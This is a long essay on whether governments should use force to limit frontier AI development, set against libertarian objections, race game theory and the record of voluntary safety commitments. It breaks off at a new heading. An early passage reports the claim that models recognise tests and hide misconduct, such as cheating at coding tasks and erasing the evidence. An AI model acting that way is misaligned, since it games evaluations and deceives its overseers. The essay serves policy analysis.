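# Is state coercion needed to limit advanced AI? The argument for it and the libertarian objection

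## What do coercion and limits on AI mean?

Political philosophers and people who work on technology policy disagree about whether states should use force to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute centres on frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Some argue that any limit on these developers will fail unless governments back it with penalties and, as a last resort, armed force. Libertarians think force is justified only, or almost only, to protect people, property and contracts. They object that central control over a technology weakens individual responsibility, violates liberty and creates a power more dangerous than the one it restrains.

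"Coercion" and "limits" are both broad terms. A government can try to limit AI by asking a company to test its model or by destroying a data centre with a missile. A cap on computing power affects different people than a ban on a particular use does.

### What there is to limit

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. Engineers write a relatively short program that runs the model on huge amounts of text and other data, scores its output, and slightly adjusts the numbers so that the next attempt scores better. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on specialised chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for an international ban on more capable AI, writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that there are hundreds of billions of these numbers, and stresses that no human decided what the finished numbers would do. Training compute is the total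 amount of arithmetic in this process, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Engineers adjust a model by its results and do not write goals into it, so the model may end up pursuing something other than what its makers or humanity want. This is called misalignment. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky argues that methods that control weaker systems will probably fail on much stronger ones, and that engineers, who normally learn from failure, may not survive this one. On this view, testing provides limited reassurance because the latest models usually recognise a test and may hide misconduct, for instance by cheating at a coding task and then removing the evidence.

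That is an advocate's account, and some people who want state action do not share it. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball doubts that AI will kill everyone and opposes pauses and bans. But he wants the state to manage the risk that people will misuse AI, for example in devastating cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. The two fears point to different limits, because outsiders can misuse a model only once they get hold of it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could do harm from inside the developer's own data centre before any release.

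The earliest thing a state could restrict is the ownership of chips. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's organisation would gather specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A cap on training compute forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP but doesn't restrict who owns chips. A research breakthrough can still produce a more capable model with the same compute, so some proposals would also restrict the development or publication of new methods. Limits on release let a company build a model but not sell access to it or publish its weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Limits on use apply last, forbidding particular applications and mostly restricting customers.

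Limits that apply earlier stop more activity that would have been harmless. For example, someone who buys ten thousand chips may only want to forecast the weather, whereas someone who breaks a rule against using AI to attack a hospital is already close to doing damage. A ban, licence or condition that applies before any harm has happened is a prior restraint. Liability, by contrast, is a court-enforced duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

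### Threats, offers and other people's ends

Much of the modern philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who went on to write the best-known academic defence of libertarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry reduces Nozick's account to six conditions. Put in terms of AI, a government coerces a developer out of training a large model if and only if:

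1. the government aims to keep the developer from choosing to train it;
2. the government communicates a claim to the developer;
3. according to that claim, the government will respond to training with some consequence that makes training less desirable than not training;
4. the developer finds the claim credible;
5. the developer does not train the model;
6. part of the developer's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

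This definition has some odd results. If the developer ignores the law and trains the model anyway, the government has only attempted coercion. Soldiers who cut the power to a data centre do not coerce its owner, because they leave the owner no choice to make. An older tradition, from Thomas Aquinas to the twentieth-century jurist Hans Kelsen, also counted direct force as coercion. The older usage suits a dispute about limiting AI better, since a threat that prevents a training run and a raid that ends one are two ways of enforcing the same decision. In this wider sense, coercion means using force or a credible threat of a penalty to make people act or refrain from acting.

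The third condition separates threats from offers, though not cleanly. A robber and a salesman both attach consequences to a choice, but only the robber leaves someone who refuses worse off than they would be without the proposal. The situation without the proposal is the baseline, and Nozick saw that it is ambiguous. Suppose a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and hardly anyone would call the slave's compliance free. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers.

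Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion*, which became the standard treatment, uses the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces people if it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be and gives them no reasonable choice but to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that accounts of this kind have trouble making sense of justified coercion, and the trouble is acute with AI. If nobody has a right to build a machine that endangers everyone, then threatening to punish the builder takes away nothing the builder was entitled to, so the threat doesn't count as coercion and the advocate of limits wins by definition. A libertarian could also win by definition, by assuming an unlimited right to train anything on one's own chips. It is clearer to call the penalty coercive in both cases and then argue about whether it is justified.

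The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that coercion occurs when "one man's actions are made to serve another man's will". The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that his preferred choice is the least painful. Hayek required both a threat of harm and an intention to bring about certain conduct, so refusing to deal with someone is not usually coercion. A famous painter who will not paint a portrait for less than a very high fee coerces nobody. But the owner of a spring in an oasis can coerce settlers if the other springs have dried up and they need his water to live.

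Hayek thought that only the threat of coercion can prevent coercion, and that free societies therefore give the state a monopoly on coercion and bind it to known general rules. In his view, people who know in advance which actions will be penalized, and can avoid them, can plan around the law much as they plan around the laws of nature. Taxes and military service are harder to avoid but at least predictable. Hayek thought people stop being free when they need permission for most of what they do.

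Murray Rothbard, a leading American libertarian, found this definition hopelessly vague. In a Mises Daily text, he confined coercion to the invasive use or threat of physical violence against someone's person or justly owned property. A published cap on training compute that applies equally to everyone fits Hayek's idea of law fairly well, while a regulator who grants or refuses permission case by case fits it badly. Under Rothbard's definition, the threat used to enforce the cap is equally coercive whether or not the cap is general and predictable.

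### From a request to a missile

*Politics as a Vocation* (1919), by the German sociologist Max Weber, defines the state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only means of a state, and governments can also put pressure on an AI developer in gentler ways.

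| Measure | What the state does | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks the developer to test or delay a model | Nothing, officially |
| Procurement condition | Buys only from developers that accept certain limits | The developer loses the sale |
| Damages | Orders the developer, through a court, to compensate people it has harmed | The court takes the money |
| Fine | Demands payment for a broken rule | The court takes the money |
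| Licence | Forbids training or release without permission | Fines, closure or prosecution |
| Criminal ban | Makes the activity a crime | Arrest and prison |
| Seizure | Takes the chips, the data centre or the model | Officers overcome the resistance |
| Military action | Captures or destroys the site, perhaps in another country | Refusal is what sets it off |

A bare request is not coercion under any of the definitions above, although a request from an official who could also withdraw a permit may carry an unspoken threat. Procurement is harder to classify. It looks like an offer, since no company has a right to the government's business, but some philosophers think an offer can coerce if the recipient cannot reasonably refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of highway money that governments grant only to states that pass particular laws. A government that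 is one customer among many resembles Hayek's painter, but one that controls something the developer needs to survive is closer to his owner of the spring. Even a pure purchase involves coercion indirectly, because, as Hayek conceded, states usually finance their non-coercive work by coercive means.

Damages and fines are directly connected to force. Suppose a regulator fines a company for training a model above a legal limit, and the company does not pay. A court orders the company's bank to hand over the money. The company has already moved it abroad, so the court orders the directors to bring it back, and when they refuse, it sends them to jail for contempt. If the directors bar the door when the police come for them, the police break it down, and if the directors shoot, the police shoot back. Yudkowsky quotes a shorter version by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, in which people who don't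 pay a tax are fined, those who don't pay the fine are jailed, and those who try to escape from jail are shot. Very few fines lead to violence, largely because everyone involved knows that continued resistance would be met with force.

In a passage that Econlib reprinted, the American philosopher and anarchist Michael Huemer bases libertarianism on three premises. One is this dependence on force, which he says virtually no one denies. The other two are that individuals should not normally coerce one another and that the state has no special moral permission to do what would be wrong for anyone else.

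However, the fact that fines are ultimately backed by guns does not by itself count against limits on AI. A court that awards damages to the victim of an AI accident relies on the same police, and so does a court that enforces a contract between two willing companies. Anyone who wants the law to protect property has already accepted this use of force. Yudkowsky also distinguishes, much as Hayek does, between banditry and force that comes from a few known sources under rules that ordinary people can learn and obey, even though the bullets do the same damage. He grants that such laws can still be very unjust.

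### Varieties of libertarian

Libertarians probably share no single principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry. They differ over why force is wrong and how much of the state to keep.

Rights-based libertarians believe that people have rights that exist before any government and bind governments as they bind everyone else. On the usual reading of Nozick, the rights against force and fraud are absolute, and no benefit to others can justify breaking them. The danger from AI, however large, would then not justify coercing a developer unless the developer was violating somebody's rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that absolute rights seem to forbid scratching one person's finger even to prevent the destruction of the whole world. The most serious warnings about AI describe a roughly similar choice.

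Consequentialist libertarians object to force because of its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry notes that many of them rely more on economics than on moral philosophy. They tend to judge general rules rather than single acts. Evidence could in principle persuade them to support limits on AI, but they would want to know what else a government would do with the powers it gained.

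Advocates of a minimal state would keep only police, courts and an army. Classical liberals, Hayek among them, accept a limited state with somewhat wider tasks, such as public goods and modest welfare payments, as long as general rules bind it. Anarcho-capitalists would abolish the state altogether. In the system Huemer described in Cato Unbound (2013), competing agencies that people hire by contract would replace the police, and private arbitrators would replace the courts. The agencies would insist that their customers settle disputes peacefully, because violence is the most expensive way to settle them. This arrangement would keep law and policing without the monopoly on force in Weber's definition of the state.

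These labels are a poor guide to someone's views on AI. Huemer, the anarchist, rejects absolute rights and accepts in Cato Unbound that coercion is sometimes needed to prevent a disaster, provided it is kept to the minimum necessary. A strict believer in the minimal state, who supports having an army and a police force, might allow less coercion than Huemer does.

Everyone in the dispute except pacifists accepts force against an aggressor. Libertarians allow it for defence and to remedy wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of rights under self-ownership, the idea that people own themselves, includes a right to restrain someone who is about to violate those rights, such as a gunman who has not yet fired. A frontier developer is a harder case, because the developer intends no harm, may well cause none, and could injure people far away who never dealt with the company. This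 case raises the question of how likely and how imminent harm must be before force is permissible.

People also disagree about who may use coercion. Huemer holds governments and private persons to the same moral rules, which removes one common reason for reserving force to governments. Yudkowsky gives a practical reason for doing so. He argues that private violence would achieve nothing, because if someone stopped one company, its rivals would buy the chips and continue, and that only a uniform law could work. He wants the law to restrict chips before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Liability alone would let a company train and release the model, and victims could sue only after they were harmed.

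## Why might AI developers need to be forced?

The case for force does not assume that AI developers are unusually greedy or reckless. It starts from the fact that each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals will do, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A developer that pushes ahead keeps most of the gain, while the danger falls on everyone.
2. Each developer therefore has a reason to push ahead, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.
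3. Promises to hold back do not remove this reason, because no developer can be sure that its rivals will keep theirs.
4. A single developer that breaks ranks can make everyone else's restraint worthless.
5. Only states can make breaking ranks costly enough for every developer at once.

Most of the argument for state coercion is much older than AI. It concerns what economists call a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it.

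### Covenants without the sword

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a state of war. They may see that fair rules would benefit them all, but pride, partiality and revenge lead them to act against those rules. Agreements alone do not help because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes rejected several ways of managing without a ruler. A small alliance fails because a slightly stronger one can attack it, a large crowd fails if each member follows their own judgement, and a common enemy unites people only while the enemy lasts. Hobbes thought bees and ants can live together without a government because their private good and their common good coincide. His remedy was for everyone to hand over the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same.

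An advocate of limits on AI needs only a penalty for one activity, which doesn't require an all-powerful sovereign. But Hobbes also noticed that kingdoms treat one another much as families did before there were kingdoms. A government can end a race between two companies on its territory, but no government has authority over two rival countries. John Locke was less gloomy about people without a ruler. He thought they could recognise the moral law and act on it, as Cato Unbound's *Kant's Hobbesian Side* (2016) recounts.

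*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), explains the incentive using herdsmen who share an open pasture. A herdsman gets the whole value of each animal he adds but suffers only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes. Suppose there are twenty herdsmen, and each extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 3 worth of damage, shared equally. The owner's share of the damage is 0.15, so he gains 0.85 overall. But if all twenty add an animal, each gains 1 and suffers 3 in damage, a net loss of 2.

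Fences can solve this problem on land, but nobody can fence the air, so Hardin thought pollution called for coercive laws or taxes. Pollution is the standard example of an externality, a harm or risk that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it. Hardin did not want to rely on conscience, because voluntary taxes would favour people without one. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Such coercion can be milder than a ban. A parking meter, for example, lets people park for as long as they like but makes a long stay expensive.

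A voluntary pause in AI development would similarly favour the least careful developer. But the argument is weaker for AI than for the pasture, because a developer whose model killed everyone would die too, whereas the herdsman escapes most of the damage he does. A developer who believes in the danger has a strong selfish reason to hold back, so whether developers need to be forced depends heavily on what they believe.

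### Good people who disagree

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) argued in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* against James Madison's claim that no government would be necessary if men were angels. Kavka's angels are honest and well-meaning, but they do not know everything, so they can disagree about what is right. Some of them will care more about the principle at stake than about settling the matter peacefully. These people tend to get their way against people who compromise, others copy them, and eventually hardly anyone gives way. A government can end the dispute by making the final decision. It also assures people who accept a compromise that the other side will honour the parts it dislikes.

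Kavka considered whether his angels could agree to binding arbitration. If they obey the arbitrator voluntarily, they will stop obeying when something they value more is at stake. If someone enforces the rulings, the enforcer is in effect a government.

Two heads of AI companies could both sincerely promise to act responsibly and then do opposite things. One might believe that every year of delay means millions of deaths that AI could prevent through better medicine, while the other believes that the next large training run could kill everyone. Real disagreements are about as deep. According to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Elon Musk plans to build a superintelligence that values truth, which would then keep humans alive because they help produce truth. Yudkowsky thinks this is groundless optimism.

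In *Why not anarchism?*, the libertarian philosophers Brennan and Freiman (2022) reply that people who steamroll everyone else are not morally perfect. Good people would see where the conflict was heading and choose a peaceful way to settle it. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues that Kavka is right only if the angels are permitted to fight, other people are permitted to create a state to stop them, and nothing milder is available. Brennan and Freiman add that a state would not end the fight anyway, since the least compromising people would try hardest to control it. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason similarly argues that ordinary people who are too selfish to pay for clean air will be too selfish to work for good government.

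Brennan and Freiman also have an answer to the lack of assurance. Suppose a project needs $100,000 and an entrepreneur asks people for $100 each. If the total falls short, everyone who paid gets the $100 back plus a $10 bonus. Paying is then worthwhile for anyone who values the project at more than $100, whether or not the others pay. In a simpler version for AI, each developer could sign a promise to pause that takes effect only when all its rivals have signed, so nobody would risk pausing alone. Signing wouldn't stop a developer from later breaking the promise. A court could hold developers to it, which libertarians can accept because they allow the state to enforce contracts. But the developers who most need restraining could refuse to sign.

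Brennan and Freiman take no position on whether actual people could live without a state. Their reply may well refute Kavka's claim about angels, but it gives much less reason to think that competing companies, run by ordinary people who disagree about the danger, will restrain themselves.

### A race between two developers

Suppose that developers A and B each choose once whether to hold back or race. If both make the same choice, they split the market and get 60 each. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. Racing also brings a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. This chance is the same whether one or both of them race, because the danger comes from the most advanced model. Multiplying by the 70% chance of survival gives these average payoffs, with A's first:

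| 30% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| A races | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 60 by holding back and 70 by racing. If B races, A gets 14 by holding back and 42 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 42 each when they could have had 60 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Letting the two inspect each other doesn't solve it, because A would still gain 10 by racing after confirming that B was holding back. A government can solve it by collecting a fine of more than 28 from any developer that races, which makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 56.

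Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 50% and leave everything else alone:

| 50% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A no longer wants to race if B holds back. But if B races, A still does better by racing, because holding back alone would not make anyone safer. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. A should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too.

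In a stag hunt, verification may be enough without punishment. A developer that intends to hold back wants its rival to know that, so it has a reason to let inspectors in. Refusing them would look suspicious. A state could still help by organising the inspections or announcing a common limit. The legal scholar Anna Lukina finds a similar idea in Thomas Aquinas and the modern legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who both thought that even a society of angels would need law to coordinate its members.

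Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses security. But the formula has no term for a disaster that ruins both countries, and the result depends largely on that omission. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that AI racing is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases the danger to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race.

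Whether developers need to be forced can depend on the level of risk, as a laboratory game shows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Each earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the same game's other rules: a race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader at the end wins 100, which the two split if they are tied. Each unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. Two companies that are always safe average 59 each. Two that are always unsafe average 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, which is less than 59 if the risk exceeds about 13%. If an unsafe company always beats a safe one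 to the prize, it gains by being unsafe against a safe rival until the risk exceeds about 51%. Between 13% and 51%, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game, however, the risk falls only on the company that takes it, whereas a catastrophe would also hit the careful one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the value of winning, and both pause, even without an agreement, if they think it would be bad enough. Between these extremes there can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or a more awkward case in which the leading state pauses and the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when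 the two are nearly level. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model does not assume that a ban is rational, because its result depends on how much the states fear losing control.

Real developers also choose more than once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises as the gap widens. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The firms cannot keep to that pace if the paper's measure of the hazard from racing is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to that pace are stable. Above 1, constant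 racing is no longer stable in the main version of the model.

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing together. But a leader won't slow down temporarily while its rival keeps racing, because it would earn 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a firm can build a lead internally before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling risk, pacing can survive only if firms deploy models soon enough after building them.

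This is good evidence that restraint without government is possible, at least in theory. But in several versions of the model, a firm that discovers cheating responds by racing forever, so the firms deter dangerous racing by threatening to race more. A government fine would deter it without adding to the danger.

Both firms in the model also agree on the size of the risk. Suppose instead that A in the tables above believes the risk is 50%, while B believes it is 30%. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because a payoff of 30 is better than 10, even though A believes that racing gives them a 50% chance of losing everything. This is the kind of disagreement Kavka described, and neither firm is acting in bad faith.

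### From two developers to ten

Restraint gets harder to maintain as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers have promised to stay below some limit, and each has a 5% chance of breaking its promise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep their promises for a year is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one breaks its promise is about 40%. That chance rises to 64% over two years and 92% over five. To keep it below 10% over a decade, each developer could have only about a one in a thousand chance of breaking its promise each year.

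The 5% figure is only an illustration and isn't based on the record of actual pledges. Developers also wouldn't act independently, since the same breakthrough or shortage of money could tempt several of them at once, and if one broke its promise, others would be more likely to follow. Still, promises that are each quite reliable can be unreliable as a group, and this general pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure.

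If a state could stop nine out of ten violations before they did any harm, the yearly chance of a successful one would fall from 40% to about 5%. Over ten years, though, the chance would be 39%, nearly the same as in one year without enforcement. So even good enforcement would delay the harm rather than permanently prevent it. Reducing the number of developers also helps. With two developers and no enforcement, the yearly chance is just under 10%. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes his political instincts as somewhat libertarian but worries that competition among powerful AI systems could be dangerous and that safety limits on them might be hard to enforce. He proposes a design that he calls collectivist and intrusive.

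### Lawful force and partial stops

This calculation matters only if one violation is enough to cause disaster. Yudkowsky defended that premise in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). Most campaigns, he argued, achieve results roughly in proportion to their effort, so blocking one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But he argued that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere. If every country except Iceland banned the work, data centres in Iceland could still produce a superintelligence that killed everyone.

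He does not want treaties for every risky product. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms bystanders, so cities and countries can try different rules. But superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he concludes that only a universal law, enforced by airstrikes if necessary, can deal with it.

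Some readers replied in the comments that local efforts do help. Closing one leading laboratory might give researchers months to improve their methods, or governments months to agree on a law. One country's limits could also make it easier for others to follow. This objection seems right, even on Yudkowsky's assumptions. Partial stops would not be enough on their own, but they could still improve the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of reaching an effective treaty. A measure that delays superintelligence by six months then adds up to about five percentage points to the chance of survival.

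Yudkowsky thinks people could easily predict and avoid the force behind such a law. A ban on spending billions on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre would add very little to what nearly everyone must already avoid doing. He considers private attacks wrong, such as the firebomb thrown at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but he argues mainly that they don't work, which gives even someone with no morals a reason to refrain. He compares them to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however desperate the parent was. Attacks also lose a movement public sympathy, and he says that nonviolent movements succeed more often.

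Readers disputed how strong the evidence for this last claim is. One who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, while another suspected that successful movements hide the violence they used. Others were uneasy that the argument relies so heavily on violence being futile, since it appears to permit violence that would succeed. When critics drew that conclusion, Yudkowsky rejected it and referred them to his earlier essay arguing that the ends do not justify the means among humans.

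A more serious objection is that states also use force unpredictably. One reader cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I because he was violating established rules. The king was part of the state, but his use of force was not lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. Another reader, from Russia, described written laws on fraud and extremism so broad that nobody can avoid breaking them, which lets the government punish anyone it chooses.

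We can test this objection by asking whether a careful person could break a particular law by accident. A published cap on training compute would be hard to break this way, because nobody accidentally trains a model on ten thousand specialised chips. Researchers could easily break a ban on "dangerous AI research", though, because they could not know in advance what an official would find dangerous. Even the cap might not stay predictable. As better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute, the government would have to keep lowering the cap until it restricted universities and small companies, or let officials decide case by case.

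The objection therefore doesn't rule out predictable force, but it does show that laws made by a state aren't always predictable. This is a problem for a worldwide ban, which would have to work in countries without the rule of law. The Russian reader suspected that a ban could work in such countries. People in Russia use VPNs to get around censorship. When technical attempts to block VPNs failed, the government ordered technology companies to block customers who used them, and the companies began to comply. An arbitrary government might enforce a ban on superintelligence very effectively if its leaders feared the technology, but its citizens would have no assurance that it would use its new powers only for that purpose.

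### Commons without a ruler

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for work that cast doubt on the need for a central enforcer. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that people sharing a resource in experiments took less of it, and earned more together, when they could talk to each other. Standard game theory predicts that talk without penalties will change nothing. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always protect resources better than the people who use them.

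Ostrom found eight design principles that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tend to follow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists them in a discussion of AI governance. AI development meets some of them better than others:

| Ostrom's principle | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Partly. Few companies can afford frontier training, but newcomers can buy chips and use improved methods. |
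| Rules that fit local conditions | Poorly. If one country allows more than the others, developers can move there. |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Poorly. Developers could write rules together, but the people at risk include nearly everyone. |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but unreleased models are not. |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Only for minor violations. A small first penalty is useless if the first violation is catastrophic. |
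| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Within a country, perhaps. Rival powers seldom accept a common judge. |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves | Uncertain. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down. |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Partly. Companies answer to governments, but no authority stands above the governments. |

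Members of Ostrom's communities watch one another and punish people who break the rules, which makes many of these communities good examples of Hardin's mutual coercion. They manage without Hobbes's single ruler, and AI developers could try to do the same. For example, companies could inspect one another's data centres and agree with chip makers to cut off anyone who cheated. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on Ostrom's distinction between open access, where anyone can take what they like, and a commons with rules. It treats the governance of AI as a problem of designing such rules, and rejects the idea that only private ownership or regulation from above can prevent a tragedy of the commons.

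Her work also gives advocates of force some reason for doubt. Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom's revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people's livelihoods* (2014) quotes an interview in which she said that people who trust one another and their officials cooperate readily, while people without trust cheat no matter how much force anyone threatens, "unless immediately facing a gun". If this is also true of companies and governments, a treaty between countries that deeply distrust each other would need inspectors almost everywhere, or some way to build trust first.

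How far Ostrom's findings apply to AI probably depends most on whether developers can survive their mistakes. A village can catch someone taking too much water one summer, impose a small fine and see what happens the next year. If the main risk from AI is a series of cyberattacks or other limited disasters, developers could learn in much the same way and tighten their rules as they went. But if a single training run could kill everyone, they would have to get the rules right before the first serious violation.

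## How well have limits held without force?

AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and for most of that time hardly anyone could punish them for breaking one. Their conduct is therefore a fair but short test of the claim that competing companies will not restrain themselves.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft, sharing information about risks, and rewarding outsiders who found weaknesses. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

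In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to check from outside whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

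A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. This matters most for weight security, the worst result, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Some high scores are no more reliable. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made images and sound, but many passed automatically because they made no models that generate either.

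The companies seem to have been most reliable where keeping a promise required little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of this the companies would have done without promising anything. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop or delay training, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would give up a lead.

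### Promises to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if they were about to reach a more dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later published broadly similar frameworks.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters were part of a stricter set of safeguards that the company switched on in May 2025.

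On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its main reason was the collective-action problem: if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. It had also proved hard to tell whether a model had reached a given capability level. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finished, stronger models were available. Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage government action, but this had been slow. Firstpost reports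 that the company also cited "heightened competition".

The promise had always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival approaching catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 change at first but came to see it more positively, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that nobody will follow. They also note that a company that must pause on reaching a threshold has a reason not to admit reaching it.

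The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals it calls non-binding. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this was never in doubt and does not oblige it to pause.

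OpenAI began rewriting its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the rewrite was not simply a retreat. Still, both companies reopened their rules as their models approached the levels at which the old rules would have required the most of them.

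Anthropic's reversal is probably the best single piece of evidence for the argument that developers need to be forced. The company believed in the danger and had publicly promised to stop, but concluded that it could not reasonably do so alone. A company that simply wanted to keep going could have given the same explanation. Williams and Freund suggest telling the two apart by whether Anthropic campaigns hard for regulation, as it should if it really believes that only collective action will work. In March 2026, they thought it was doing less than its reasoning called for.

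### Companies that held back

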